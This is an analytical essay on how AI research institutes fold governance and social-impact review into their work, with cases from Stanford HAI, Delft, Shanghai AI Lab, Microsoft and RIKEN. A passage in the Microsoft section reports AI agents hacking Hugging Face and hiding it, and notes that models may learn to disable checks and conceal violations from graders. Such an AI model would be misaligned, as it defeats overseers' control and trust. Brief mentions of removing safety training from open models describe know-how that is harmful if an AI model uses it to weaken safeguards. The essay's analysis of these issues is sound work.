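# How research institutes build governance and social impact into AI research

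## Why institutes try to consider social effects before the research is done

Since about 2019, many universities and public research bodies have founded institutes that promise to study the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), and the rules that should apply to it, alongside the technology itself. One of the best known is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its founders pledged in *Opening the Gate* (2019) to forecast AI's effects on people and to use those forecasts to guide its development. Such promises rest on the claim that some of the choices that determine whom a system will help or harm are made at the very start of a project and are hard to change later.

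### A choice of label

An algorithm used in American health care illustrates such a choice. Large health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to score patients and identify those with the greatest need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital with their medical records. At the score that marked patients for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 conditions against 3.8).

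The problem was the label, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. The developers had chosen medical spending in the coming year. The program predicted spending well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But among equally ill patients, Black patients' costs were on average $1,801 lower per year, partly because they had poorer access to care, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but that did not prevent this understatement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the program broke no regulator's rule.

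Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the label mattered by training new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients (its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model), which is a real loss if the aim is to save money. In a separate simulation, which swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the gap in illness closed, the Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People often quote this larger effect, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* wrongly attributes it to a change of label. The retrained models are the better guide to what choosing a different label at the outset would have achieved.

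Doctors' judgement did little to correct the under-representation of Black patients. Doctors saw background information on patients above a lower cut-off and could enrol them. The patients enrolled in the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had been picked at random from people with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

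The developers followed common practice, so it would be unfair to call them unusually careless. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost, and academic groups and government agencies built similar ones. But the program failed because health systems spend less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, which, according to the paper, researchers had known for at least two decades. Somebody who knew that literature could have objected when the developers chose cost as the label, although one case cannot show how often such a person would be heard.

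### Governance, human-centred AI, safety and ethics

The institutes draw on several bodies of work whose names overlap in ordinary use.

*Governance* means the laws, standards, institutional rules and oversight that determine how people build and use AI. It includes a hospital's purchasing rules and a university's grant conditions as well as statutes. AI research is *governance-integrated* when people who can influence the project consider its social effects and governance from the design stage.

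*Human-centred AI* is an approach that starts from the people a system affects and aims to extend their abilities and keep them in control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, who founded the Stanford institute, wrote that AI should augment human capabilities and not replace humans.

*Technical safety research* aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It includes alignment (making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value), robustness (keeping its behaviour sound under unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs) and evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do).

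*AI ethics research* deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the distribution of AI's benefits and harms. The study of the hospital program is a standard example. A safety researcher would also recognise the fault, since the hospitals wanted a measure of need and got a model trained on something else. AI ethics and AI safety have different emphases and communities, but their subject matter overlaps.

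### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until harm appears and then correcting it often disappoints. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what they should change. By the time they know the effects, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the argument to AI, quotes his summary of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

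*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology's effects are hard to predict early and hard to control later. The effects depend on the products that firms make from the technology and on how people change their behaviour around those products, none of which has happened yet at the early stage. Later, firms and users acquire an interest in keeping things as they are. Legislatures and courts also move more slowly than the technologies they deal with, which scholars call the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites generative AI as a recent example, since many of its risks became apparent only after it was widely deployed.

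Collingridge believed that technology could still be controlled, although the dilemma would rule this out if taken at full strength. He recommended making decisions that people can cheaply reverse, which means keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs and small units where possible, and continuing to look for errors after deployment. This often sacrifices some economies of scale. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. This matters for AI institutes because the remedies require less foresight than many of the institutes' promises do. A team that cannot predict how its model will affect a hospital can still store its data so that somebody could retrain the model on another label.

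The historical record in *Social Control of Technological Risks* is also more encouraging than the dilemma alone suggests. Societies have managed new technologies fairly well when the harm occurs in a familiar way, such as when a new kind of factory emits a known pollutant. The hospital program arguably fits this description, because it was new software whose data contained an old, documented distortion. Research is also a favourable case, because it can be controlled even when its risks are poorly understood. In the early recombinant DNA experiments, for example, very little was known about the risks, but control was strong because public funders could attach conditions or stop the work, and the researchers formed a small, connected community.

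This seems to apply only partly to AI, because the article lists AI among the diffuse, loosely defined technologies that are hardest to manage.

In the DNA case, the feared accident would have happened in the laboratory, where the funder had authority. Most harms from AI research arise later, when other people use a model in ways its makers may not have had in mind. An institute therefore has the most influence early on, when it knows least about those uses, and some of the harms it would like to prevent will happen where it has no authority.

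### What review boards leave out

Universities already review research before it starts. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research for risks to participants, must approve most federally funded studies of human subjects. The governing regulation, the Common Rule, dates from 1991 and draws its principles from the Belmont Report, which followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The rule requires boards to weigh the risks to subjects against the expected benefits, including the value of the knowledge gained. But boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy (eCFR, *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, as of July 2026).

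The limit has a reasonable purpose, since a board free to weigh a study's influence on policy could block findings it disliked. Researchers already worry about boards that exceed their remit. For AI, though, the excluded effects are often the main ones. Elisa Hurley, then head of the research-ethics association PRIM&R, made this point in PRIM&R's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022), using the hospital program as her example. She argued that the gravest risks fall on the people a model is later used on, who may not be the people whose data trained it.

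Suppose a university team had built the hospital program from insurance records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the Common Rule would not cover the work if the records carried no identifying details. If the records identified patients but fell under the federal health-privacy rule, the Common Rule would exempt the study to avoid duplicate regulation. If a board reviewed the study anyway, its members would ask about the patients' privacy and consent, but probably not about the choice of spending as the label.

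In 2022, a committee advising HHS, the US federal health department, reached much the same view. It concluded that much AI research complies with the rules but may not protect people adequately. It thought most boards would read the limit on long-range effects as ruling out protection against harms to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. It also objected that boards may count benefits to society at large but not the matching risks. The committee proposed that the department consider harms and benefits to affected groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. It was wary of leaving this to individual institutions because protection could then be uneven, which is a fair objection to relying on institutes alone.

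Other safeguards also have gaps. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) note that checklists and drop-in advice reach only the researchers who choose to use them, and that conferences requiring an ethics statement receive it only after the research is done. They wanted a step that applies to everyone and comes before a team has fixed its data, models and evaluation methods, so they created Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which withholds grant money until researchers have addressed their project's risks to society.

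### Two precedents

The practice of funding social research alongside science is older than the AI institutes. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA, had a US programme on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The National Institutes of Health reserved a fixed share of its genome budget for this work, at first 3% and later 5%. This gave scholars steady money to study questions such as genetic privacy and discrimination, but it did not by itself give them a say in what the sequencing laboratories did. Genus and Stirling describe later attempts to overcome the limits of the ELSI approach through more active public engagement in science.

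Responsible research and innovation, an approach that spread through European and British research policy in the 2010s, tried to bring such questions closer to the decisions. The European Union made it a theme running across Horizon 2020, its research-funding programme. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave the approach its most cited form in 2013, with four dimensions:

- **Anticipation:** researchers explore what their work might lead to, including effects nobody intends, without claiming to predict the future.
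- **Inclusion:** they bring in members of the public and others with a stake in the outcome.
- **Reflexivity:** they examine their own purposes and assumptions, and so do the funders and institutions behind them.
- **Responsiveness:** they change the direction or pace of the work in answer to what they learn.

Responsiveness is the most demanding requirement, because a team can hold workshops, write scenarios and reflect at length, and still train its model on the label it first thought of. Genus and Stirling see a similar tendency for projects to spend more effort on how to carry out a chosen course than on which course to choose, and to keep public engagement at the margins of decisions. They also find little provision for differences in power between participants. The same problem arises within a research team when the lead scientist can ignore the ethicist.

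### Where an institute can act

An institute can try to influence a decision like the choice of label in several ways. It can state in its charter what its research is for and what it will refuse to do. It can staff projects so that someone close to the work knows, for example, how medical spending differs between groups of patients. It can ask for changes before it releases grant money, which is probably its strongest influence on a project. A social scientist or ethicist involved in daily project work can raise an objection in the same week that the engineers make the decision. The institute's public outputs, such as measurements of AI systems and advice to governments, can affect systems that other organisations build. The hospital program was a commercial product, so a university's internal procedures would not have applied to it. The institute's funding sources affect all of these efforts,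 because they influence which questions its researchers can pursue, how much computing power they have and which models they can examine.

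## The principles institutes adopt and what they rule out

Most institutes begin with a short list of principles, and some companies now publish similar lists. A principle matters to research only if it would sometimes stop or change a project, so it helps to ask what each one would forbid, who decides whether a project breaks it, and who checks. The hospital program is a convenient test case because its fault is well documented.

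### Stanford's three principles

In 2019 Stanford HAI announced three principles. The institute must study and forecast AI's human impact and guide AI's development accordingly. AI applications should augment human capabilities, not replace humans. The institute must also develop intelligence "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence". The shorter 2026 version on the institute's *About* page is that AI should be guided by its human impact, designed to augment rather than replace people, and inspired by human intelligence.

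The longer text placed duties on the institute, and an outsider could have held the institute to those duties by asking to see the forecasts. The shorter text describes what AI should be like but makes no one responsible for achieving it. HAI probably hasn't backed away from those duties, though, since its notice for its opening symposium in March 2019 already used wording close to today's.

The human-impact principle does not rule out anything specific. It would have required the makers of the hospital program to look for effects on patients, but they would still have needed someone who knew to look at differences in medical spending. The program would easily have met the second principle, because it only ranked patients and doctors could enrol others.

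The third principle is more of a research bet than a restriction, and its 2019 form is in tension with the second. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who leads HAI's Digital Economy Lab, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that the better machines imitate people, the more easily employers can substitute them for workers, who then lose bargaining power. An institute that fully succeeded in building human-like intelligence would make it much cheaper to replace workers.

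### Meaningful human control at Delft

Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands built a research programme, AiTech, around "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners wanted people to keep control of lethal force. Two Delft philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave it a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility on which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Their account has two conditions:

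- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** for any outcome, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

These two conditions are stricter than the common demand for a "human in the loop", since an operator who approves every recommendation by habit meets neither. They are looser in one respect, because a system can meet both even when nobody is steering it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman similarly holds that a system can have both high automation and high human control.

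A fatal accident shows how the test works. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This was a failure of tracking, since everyone involved would have agreed that a person in the road is a reason to brake. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But tracing requires more than formally making someone responsible. Uber had given her a monitoring task that people are known to do badly, and the board also criticised the company's supervision of its drivers.

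The hospital program also fails the tracking condition, because its scores followed spending rather than medical need, which was the hospitals' reason for using it. Of the principles compared here, tracking comes closest to identifying this fault in advance. It works only if a team writes down the reasons a system should respond to, and people often disagree about them. A hospital's finance office, for example, might have said that the reason was to control costs.

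*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) tries to make the idea easier for engineers to use. It asks a team, for instance, to define the morally sensitive situations in which a system may operate, and to match each person's responsibility to their ability and authority to control the system. The second requirement would have counted against Uber's arrangement. Neither requirement gives a threshold at which control stops being meaningful.

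### The AI-45° law

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has a principle that safety should advance in step with capability, which Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards AI-45° Law*. On a graph of safety against capability, balanced progress follows a 45-degree line. The paper also describes "red lines", which AI must not cross, and "yellow lines", which serve as earlier warnings. It sorts safety methods into three layers: approximate alignment, methods that let people inspect and intervene in a system, and systems that can reflect on their own behaviour.

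The paper recommends the "law" but does not require strict adherence. Xinhua Silk Road reports that the balance may fluctuate but should not stay below or above 45 degrees for long, because this would hinder development and industrial application. Unlike most safety principles, this one could therefore be cited by a laboratory to argue against safety work that slows its products.

Another difficulty is that an angle on a graph depends on the units of the axes, and nobody has a common unit for safety and capability. The angle therefore depends largely on the choice of measures. Suppose that over a year a model goes from completing one-hour tasks to completing ten-hour tasks, while the share of attacks that get past its safeguards falls from 10% to 1%. Both improved tenfold as ratios, which puts the model exactly on the line. But in percentage points, resistance to attack rose by nine, from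 90% to 99%, and it can rise by at most one more point however capable the model becomes.

Equal progress may also not be enough. If safety starts well behind capability and both then advance at the same rate, the gap never closes. Safety would have to advance faster than capability until it returned to the line, and the people applying the law would have to set a deadline for that.

Shanghai AI Lab has used the principle to organise research. Its AI45 group describes its aim as a move from "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI", meaning that developers should make safety part of how they build a model. In *SafeWork-R1*, a July 2025 paper with the law in its title, Bao, Chen and colleagues trained an existing model further with rewards for safe behaviour. They reported an average improvement of 46.54% on safety benchmarks without loss of general ability. They also reported that safety and capability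 improved together in all three other models they trained with the same method. This is useful evidence that the two aims need not conflict, at least in models of these sizes.

### Microsoft's draft code

Companies also write principles. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is more specific than any of the three above. Its overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that models must not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations, or try to evade human oversight. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) adds that they must never resist correction or shutdown.

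Developers commonly reward a model for completing tasks, which can teach it to use any available means, such as disabling a check that stands in its way. Under Microsoft's draft code, a model that breaks the code in training has failed, even if it finished the task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) likewise reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. In principle, the rule removes the incentive to break the code, but a grader must notice the violation, and models may learn to hide it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the matter was urgent because some 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and had at times tried to hide what they had done.

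Microsoft's code also asserts that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Others leave the question open, including Anthropic, whose equivalent document for its Claude models describes the company as deeply uncertain whether Claude could develop sentience or moral status. Microsoft's assertion is a factual claim as much as a rule of conduct, and a public consultation cannot establish whether it is true.

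The prohibitions are narrow enough for an outsider to test, which is a considerable advantage over "guided by human impact". But they restrict how a model behaves and do little to restrict how people use it. For example, software that followed instructions to score patients by their expected costs would break none of the rules mentioned here.

### Who decides and who checks

In each of these cases, the people who wrote the principle, or their colleagues, also interpret it. Zhou Bowen, a co-author of the AI-45° paper, is the Shanghai laboratory's director and chief scientist, according to the Shanghai government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). His position does give the principle a powerful sponsor. Yang and colleagues include a short section on governance, but they don't name anyone who would measure the angle or declare that a model had crossed a red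 line.

Delft's philosophers wrote a test that engineers, buyers and regulators can choose to apply. Microsoft has more direct authority because it trains the models that its code covers. It consulted experts on the draft, gave the public six weeks to comment, and plans to publish a revised version by the end of 2026 and train models on it from 2027. The company makes the final decision on the text. The code covers only Microsoft's in-house models, not the models from other companies that it also sells access to. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to undermine human control. An outside body with the right to publish its findings would be a stronger check than this self-assessment.

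Stanford's principles are the vaguest, but the institute can withhold funding. HAI, which merged with Stanford Data Science in 2026, puts all funding proposals through the Ethics and Society Review, according to Stanford HAI's *Powering the Moonshot for Human-Centered AI*. A vague principle tied to funding may well change more projects than a precise one that no one has to follow. The review covers only projects proposed for HAI funding.

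### A tool that does half of a clerk's job

"Augment, do not replace" is probably the most popular of these principles. Suleyman has also said that Microsoft designs its AI "to serve humans, not replace them" (TechRadar, *We need an AI that places humanity first*). The principle cannot be only a rule about design.

In a hypothetical insurance office, ten clerks process 400 claims a day. Each clerk spends half the day copying details from forms into a database and the other half telephoning claimants and settling unclear cases. A university team builds a tool that does all the copying. Each claim now takes half as much of a clerk's time, and the manager has several options.

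1. The office handles the same 400 claims with ten clerks, who spend the freed time on unclear cases. The tool has augmented them.
2. The office handles the same 400 claims with five clerks. The tool has replaced the other five.
3. The insurer cuts its prices, attracts more customers and receives 800 claims a day. It needs all ten clerks again, perhaps at the expense of clerks at a rival firm.

The software is the same in all three cases. If the tool saves a share *s* of the time per claim and the number of claims grows by a factor *d*, the office needs 10 × *d* × (1 − *s*) clerks. It keeps all ten only if *d* reaches 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 in this example. If checking the tool's work reduces *s* to 0.4, the office needs six clerks for the old workload, and claims must grow by two thirds to keep ten busy. The designers control neither the manager's decision nor the demand for insurance.

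Design still matters, mainly because it determines which part of the job the tool takes over. If the tool settled the unclear cases and left the clerks to copy forms, the office could hire less skilled people and pay them less. David Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), found this pattern in decades of American data. When automation removed the less expert tasks from an occupation, as it did for accounting clerks, wages tended to rise and employment to fall. Removing the expert tasks, as happened with inventory clerks, tended to have the opposite effect because more people could do the work. So a tool that "augments" workers may still reduce their number, and one that keeps many people employed may make their jobs worse.

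HAI's showcase omits the employer's role. Under the heading "A helping hand, not a pink slip", the *Moonshot* brochure describes a study of 5,179 customer support agents who received an AI assistant. Their productivity rose by 14% on average, with the largest gains among novices, and fewer agents left. The agents in the study benefited, but a 14% gain also means that about 12% fewer agents could handle the same number of calls, and the study's design could not show the effect on overall employment. The same brochure quotes a Stanford radiologist as saying, "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't", which implies that augmenting one worker can mean replacing another.

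Later research from Brynjolfsson's laboratory was less encouraging. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and employment held up better where they used it to assist with tasks. This suggests that the distinction between augmenting and replacing workers reflects a real difference in how AI affects employment, although payroll records cannot fully separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring.

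An institute could turn the augmentation principle into a test that projects can fail. It would ask who will use the tool, which tasks they will keep, and what the employer has agreed to do with the time saved. Without those answers, a promise to augment depends on someone else's decision. Stanford's ethics reviewers have objected when researchers offered such a promise as a safeguard.

### When the job is research

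AI now does a growing share of research, including research on AI, which puts researchers in the clerk's position. HAI lists accelerating discovery as one of its three main purposes. It scheduled a talk for 30 November 2026 by Richard Socher, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who proposes applying AI first to AI research and then to research in every other field. According to the announcement, this is how "we can far exceed where human-led research can take us".

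An institute can host a speaker without agreeing with him, but it is hard to say whether his proposal breaks HAI's second principle. It does if the principle is meant to protect the role of the people who now do research. Few institutes would accept that reading, because they would have to turn down discoveries to keep researchers busy. If the principle is instead meant to protect human abilities in general, the proposal is allowed, because patients benefit from a new drug whoever discovered it. That goal is easier to defend, but the principle then rules out very little, since almost any useful automation augments somebody.

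Delft's tracing condition may be more helpful here because it directs attention to particular decisions. Suppose an AI agent builds a health model overnight and chooses medical spending as the label because the spending records are complete. In the morning the team sees a high accuracy figure, but no person made the most important decision, the choice of label, or can answer for it. A rule that a named person must choose the label and be able to explain the choice would add perhaps an hour to the project. Some results, such as formal mathematical proofs, need less of this protection because software can check them line by line, whether or not a person found them.

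The Shanghai and Microsoft principles appear firmer on AI that improves itself. Yang and colleagues include autonomous improvement among their red lines. Suleyman has said that humanist superintelligence cannot have total autonomy, improve itself or set its own goals, according to Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*. Microsoft's framework is more permissive. It tracks a model's ability to do expert-level AI research on its own as a high-risk capability, which commits Microsoft to testing for that ability but does not ban it. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Suleyman also wants capability and governance to advance together, which is close to the AI-45° idea.

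It is hard to say where self-improvement begins. The best-known attempt to draw the line is a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, which said that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A company could meet this wording if its staff approved a research plan and then left AI agents to write the code, run the experiments and train the next model. As people do less of the work, this limit depends more on the quality of their approval, and people who no longer follow the details are less able to judge when to refuse.

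### Openness and the Alpaca demo

HAI also commits to publishing its research, releasing models, software and datasets, and making its teaching widely available. It calls this openness "academia's core advantage". HAI argues that other researchers can reproduce a result, find its errors and build on it only if they have the materials behind it. It also argues that universities can supply what the strongest American companies will not, since those companies keep their best models closed.

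Nobody can recall a model once it has been openly released. A company that offers access over the internet can watch for abuse, block a user or fix a fault. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, they can run it privately and alter it. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes removing the safety training from a Meta model for less than $200. Openness therefore conflicts with HAI's first principle, because the institute gives up most of its power to guide a model's effects when it publishes the weights.

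In March 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, part of HAI, released Alpaca, a small language model that followed instructions, at a time when academics had few such models they could examine in detail. They started from 175 tasks written by people and had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more examples with answers, for less than $500. They then trained the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA model on these examples for three hours, for under $100. In a blind comparison, the team preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

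The Alpaca team published the data, the training code and a public demonstration. They added a content filter and prohibited commercial use. They acknowledged that Alpaca produced falsehoods and that bad actors might benefit, but judged that the value to research outweighed these risks. About a week later they took the demonstration down because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters, an HAI spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site.

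The data and code stayed online, and outside programmers had already made a version that one person could train on a consumer graphics card within hours. The withdrawal removed the only part of the release that Stanford could still supervise. Little serious harm seems to have followed, probably more because the model's abilities were limited than because of the filter or the licence. With a stronger model, the team would have needed to decide whether to release it before publishing the method.

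How much this matters depends on what a release adds to the means people already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, several of them at Stanford, argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure this extra risk against existing tools such as web search and closed models, and found that most studies of misuse had not done so. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted that openness had served software well but expected some future models to be too dangerous to release. They suggested that developers could secure many of the benefits by giving selected researchers access. The two positions are compatible, because the evidence the first demands has to be gathered again as models improve. A finding of little extra risk in 2024 does not show that a model released in 2026 adds little risk.

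HAI now says it builds open models for specific domains. This lowers the risk in many fields, though not in biology, where a specialised model can be more dangerous than a general one. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation that works with Stanford, tried a compromise in 2025 with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It published the weights, code and data but excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) then trained the released model further on 110 viruses that infect people and recovered some of the missing ability.

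## How institutes arrange people and departments

A health economist who knows that hospitals spend less on Black patients can object to using cost as a label only if she hears about the project in time. That depends partly on which department employs her, who pays for her hours, and whether the engineers have any reason to talk to her. Institutes have organised their people and departments in at least five ways. Stanford draws professors from across the university into a hub. A Japanese centre kept technical and social research in separate divisions under one director, Sweden runs two parallel programmes, Oxford put its institute in the philosophy faculty, and Denmark spread a national centre over five universities.

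### A hub across seven schools

Stanford HAI includes faculty and students from all seven of Stanford's schools, including medicine, law and business. Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026) puts HAI's network at more than 400 scholars. Professors in the network normally hold their posts in ordinary departments, and the institute offers them grants, fellowships, computing time and contact with each other. Even HAI's director, James Landay, is a professor of computer science with a chair in the School of Engineering.

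HAI has helped hire junior and senior professors, and donors have paid for chairs that carry its name, one of which went to the computer scientist Yejin Choi in 2025. Stanford Data Science, the initiative that merged with HAI in May 2026, recruited professors jointly with departments. In a joint hire, the department usually has the main say over tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant after a trial period of several years. Stanford's announcements do not say who controls HAI's budget.

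HAI had awarded $60 million in grants by the time of the merger, about seven years after its launch. That is modest for an institute of this size, roughly $21,000 per person per year if spread evenly over 400 scholars. The grants actually went to far fewer people in larger amounts, but the average is too low for HAI to be most members' main employer, though it can pay for projects.

For its first six years, HAI was also separate from the Stanford AI Laboratory, the university's main group of AI engineers. In February 2025, the computer scientist Carlos Guestrin became the laboratory's director, and the university announced a closer link between the laboratory and HAI. The headline of Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2025) describes the laboratory as joining efforts with both the computer science department and HAI, which suggests a partnership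 more than a takeover.

The 2026 merger went further, putting two organisations under one name and one director. Landay gave mostly practical reasons for it in Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026). Research on health-care delivery, for example, needs large and often sensitive datasets and the means to run AI on them. Stanford Data Science had people who knew how to handle such data, and a computing cluster called Marlowe. Emmanuel Candès, the mathematician and statistician who launched the initiative, became an associate director of HAI with responsibility for computing.

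Landay also plans project teams of 20 to 30people, rather than the five or so in a usual academic laboratory. A team would include professors, postdoctoral researchers, graduate students, research engineers, data scientists, programme managers and designers. This would address a weakness of university research, where graduate students come and go and seldom have time to maintain software or clean a hospital's records. Landay's list does not mention lawyers, ethicists or social scientists, although the professors could come from any of those fields. He has separately urged researchers to consider a project's effects on users, communities and society from the start.

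HAI probably cannot afford many such teams without new money. At an assumed $150,000 a year per member, which may be low for research engineers, a team of 25 would cost $3.75 million a year, over 40% of what HAI has awarded in an average year. Most projects would therefore continue with small groups, and their engineers and social scientists would meet through shared grants, HAI's research centres and seminars.

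A hub tends to fail when its members use it only as a label. Professors answer to the departments that promote them, so they can accept a grant, put the institute's name on work they would have done anyway, and rarely see a colleague from another school. Growth can make this worse. Stanford Data Science brought research centres for astrophysics, neuroscience and sustainability into HAI when the two merged, and examining AI's effects on society is now one of HAI's three pillars, beside scientific discovery and education. Some technical projects, such as a search for planets, do not need an ethicist. But if HAI adds many technical projects and few social scientists, each social scientist has more projects to follow. The merger could also help, because a larger institute has more grants and computing time to which it can attach conditions.

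Other hubs also depend on departments. The University of Maryland refined its plan for an AI institute with the deans of all 12 colleges and schools, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Launches Institute Focused on Ethical AI Development*. The institute started with more than 100 professors who already studied or taught AI, and expected to hire more. Consulting the deans was sensible because they usually have a lot of influence over which posts a university fills.

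### Technical and social divisions in one centre

The Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) belongs to RIKEN, a large Japanese public research organisation. It opened in 2016 and built up three research groups. One developed general machine-learning methods, another applied AI to problems such as cancer and earthquakes, and the third, which dates from January 2017, studied AI in society. The centre had its own full-time researchers, unlike a hub. In December 2023 there were 137 of them, many on fixed-term contracts, along with 284 visiting researchers. The science ministry, MEXT, funded the centre through a subsidy and proposed about 3.1 billion yen for fiscal 2024 in its budget sheet, *人工知能/ビッグデータ/IoT/サイバーセキュリティ統合プロジェクト* (2024).

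The society group was always the centre's smallest. It had 7 of the 52 teams in 2018 and 6 of 46 in 2025, according to director Masashi Sugiyama's ten-year review, *理研AIPセンター 10年の振り返りと今後の方向性* (杉山, 2026).

Some of the group's work was more technical than its name suggests. Koiti Hasida, who led the group, describes the results team by team in *理研AIPセンター 社会における人工知能研究グループ研究成果* (橋田, 2026). Jun Sakuma's team worked on security, including ways to stop outsiders from merging a published model with others. Hiromi Arai's unit contributed to a system that compares a person's decisions with those of a model trained to be fair and shows the person where they differ. Takahiro Hoshino's team improved government statistics. It also asked 101 senior auditors how much of their work AI could take over within ten years. The auditors estimated 71% for routine audit procedures and 10% for dealing with clients.

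The remaining teams were closer to law and policy. Hiroshi Nakagawa's team studied whether an AI agent could hold assets and pay for the losses it causes, and he helped write the Japanese government's principles for human-centred AI. Hasida's own team worked on an international standard for the logs that AI systems keep. Users would receive the log data so that they and independent parties could help manage the risks. Hasida expects the standard to support the EU's AI Act. Most of this work would have been of some use to a scientist or engineer.

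It is less clear that many did. The two reviews don't describe any requirement for the centre's medical AI teams to consult the society group before choosing data or labels. Technical researchers did cooperate across the divisions. For instance, Sakuma's team worked with Ichiro Takeuchi, a statistician in the applications group, on a program that classifies lymphomas and shows which cells support the diagnosis. The reviews give no similar example involving the legal scholars.

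The ministry's ten-year subsidy to the centre was due to end in March 2026, and by January 2024 nobody had announced what would follow. MEXT's *AIP センターの今後の在り方に関する検討について* (2024) acknowledged that this uncertainty was making it hard to hire researchers and start projects.

In April 2026 RIKEN AIP reorganised into groups for mathematical, domain and physical intelligence, and closed its society group. Three of the society group's six teams moved to other groups. Arai's safety unit and Hoshino's statistics team joined the mathematical group, and Sakuma's security team joined the physical group, whose work includes robots. The centre's *Organization* page lists the other three teams, on law, on science and society, and on personal data, as closed. Several related teams had closed earlier, including those on information law in 2020 and on AI ethics and society in 2022.

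The centre also changed how it describes itself. In July 2025 it still promised research on the ethical, legal and social issues that AI causes in its pamphlet (RIKEN AIP, 2025). In the equivalent text of *RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project* (RIKEN AIP, 2026), it promises mathematical foundations for trustworthy AI. Social questions remain mainly where researchers can express them as equations or test them on data. For example, the new structure includes a team on the mathematics of fair group decisions.

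Sugiyama's review gives no reason for closing the group. The government may have expected other bodies to take over some of the group's work. MEXT's *AIP センターの今後の在り方について* (2024) notes that Japan set up a separate AI safety institute in February 2024, but any link to the decision is a guess.

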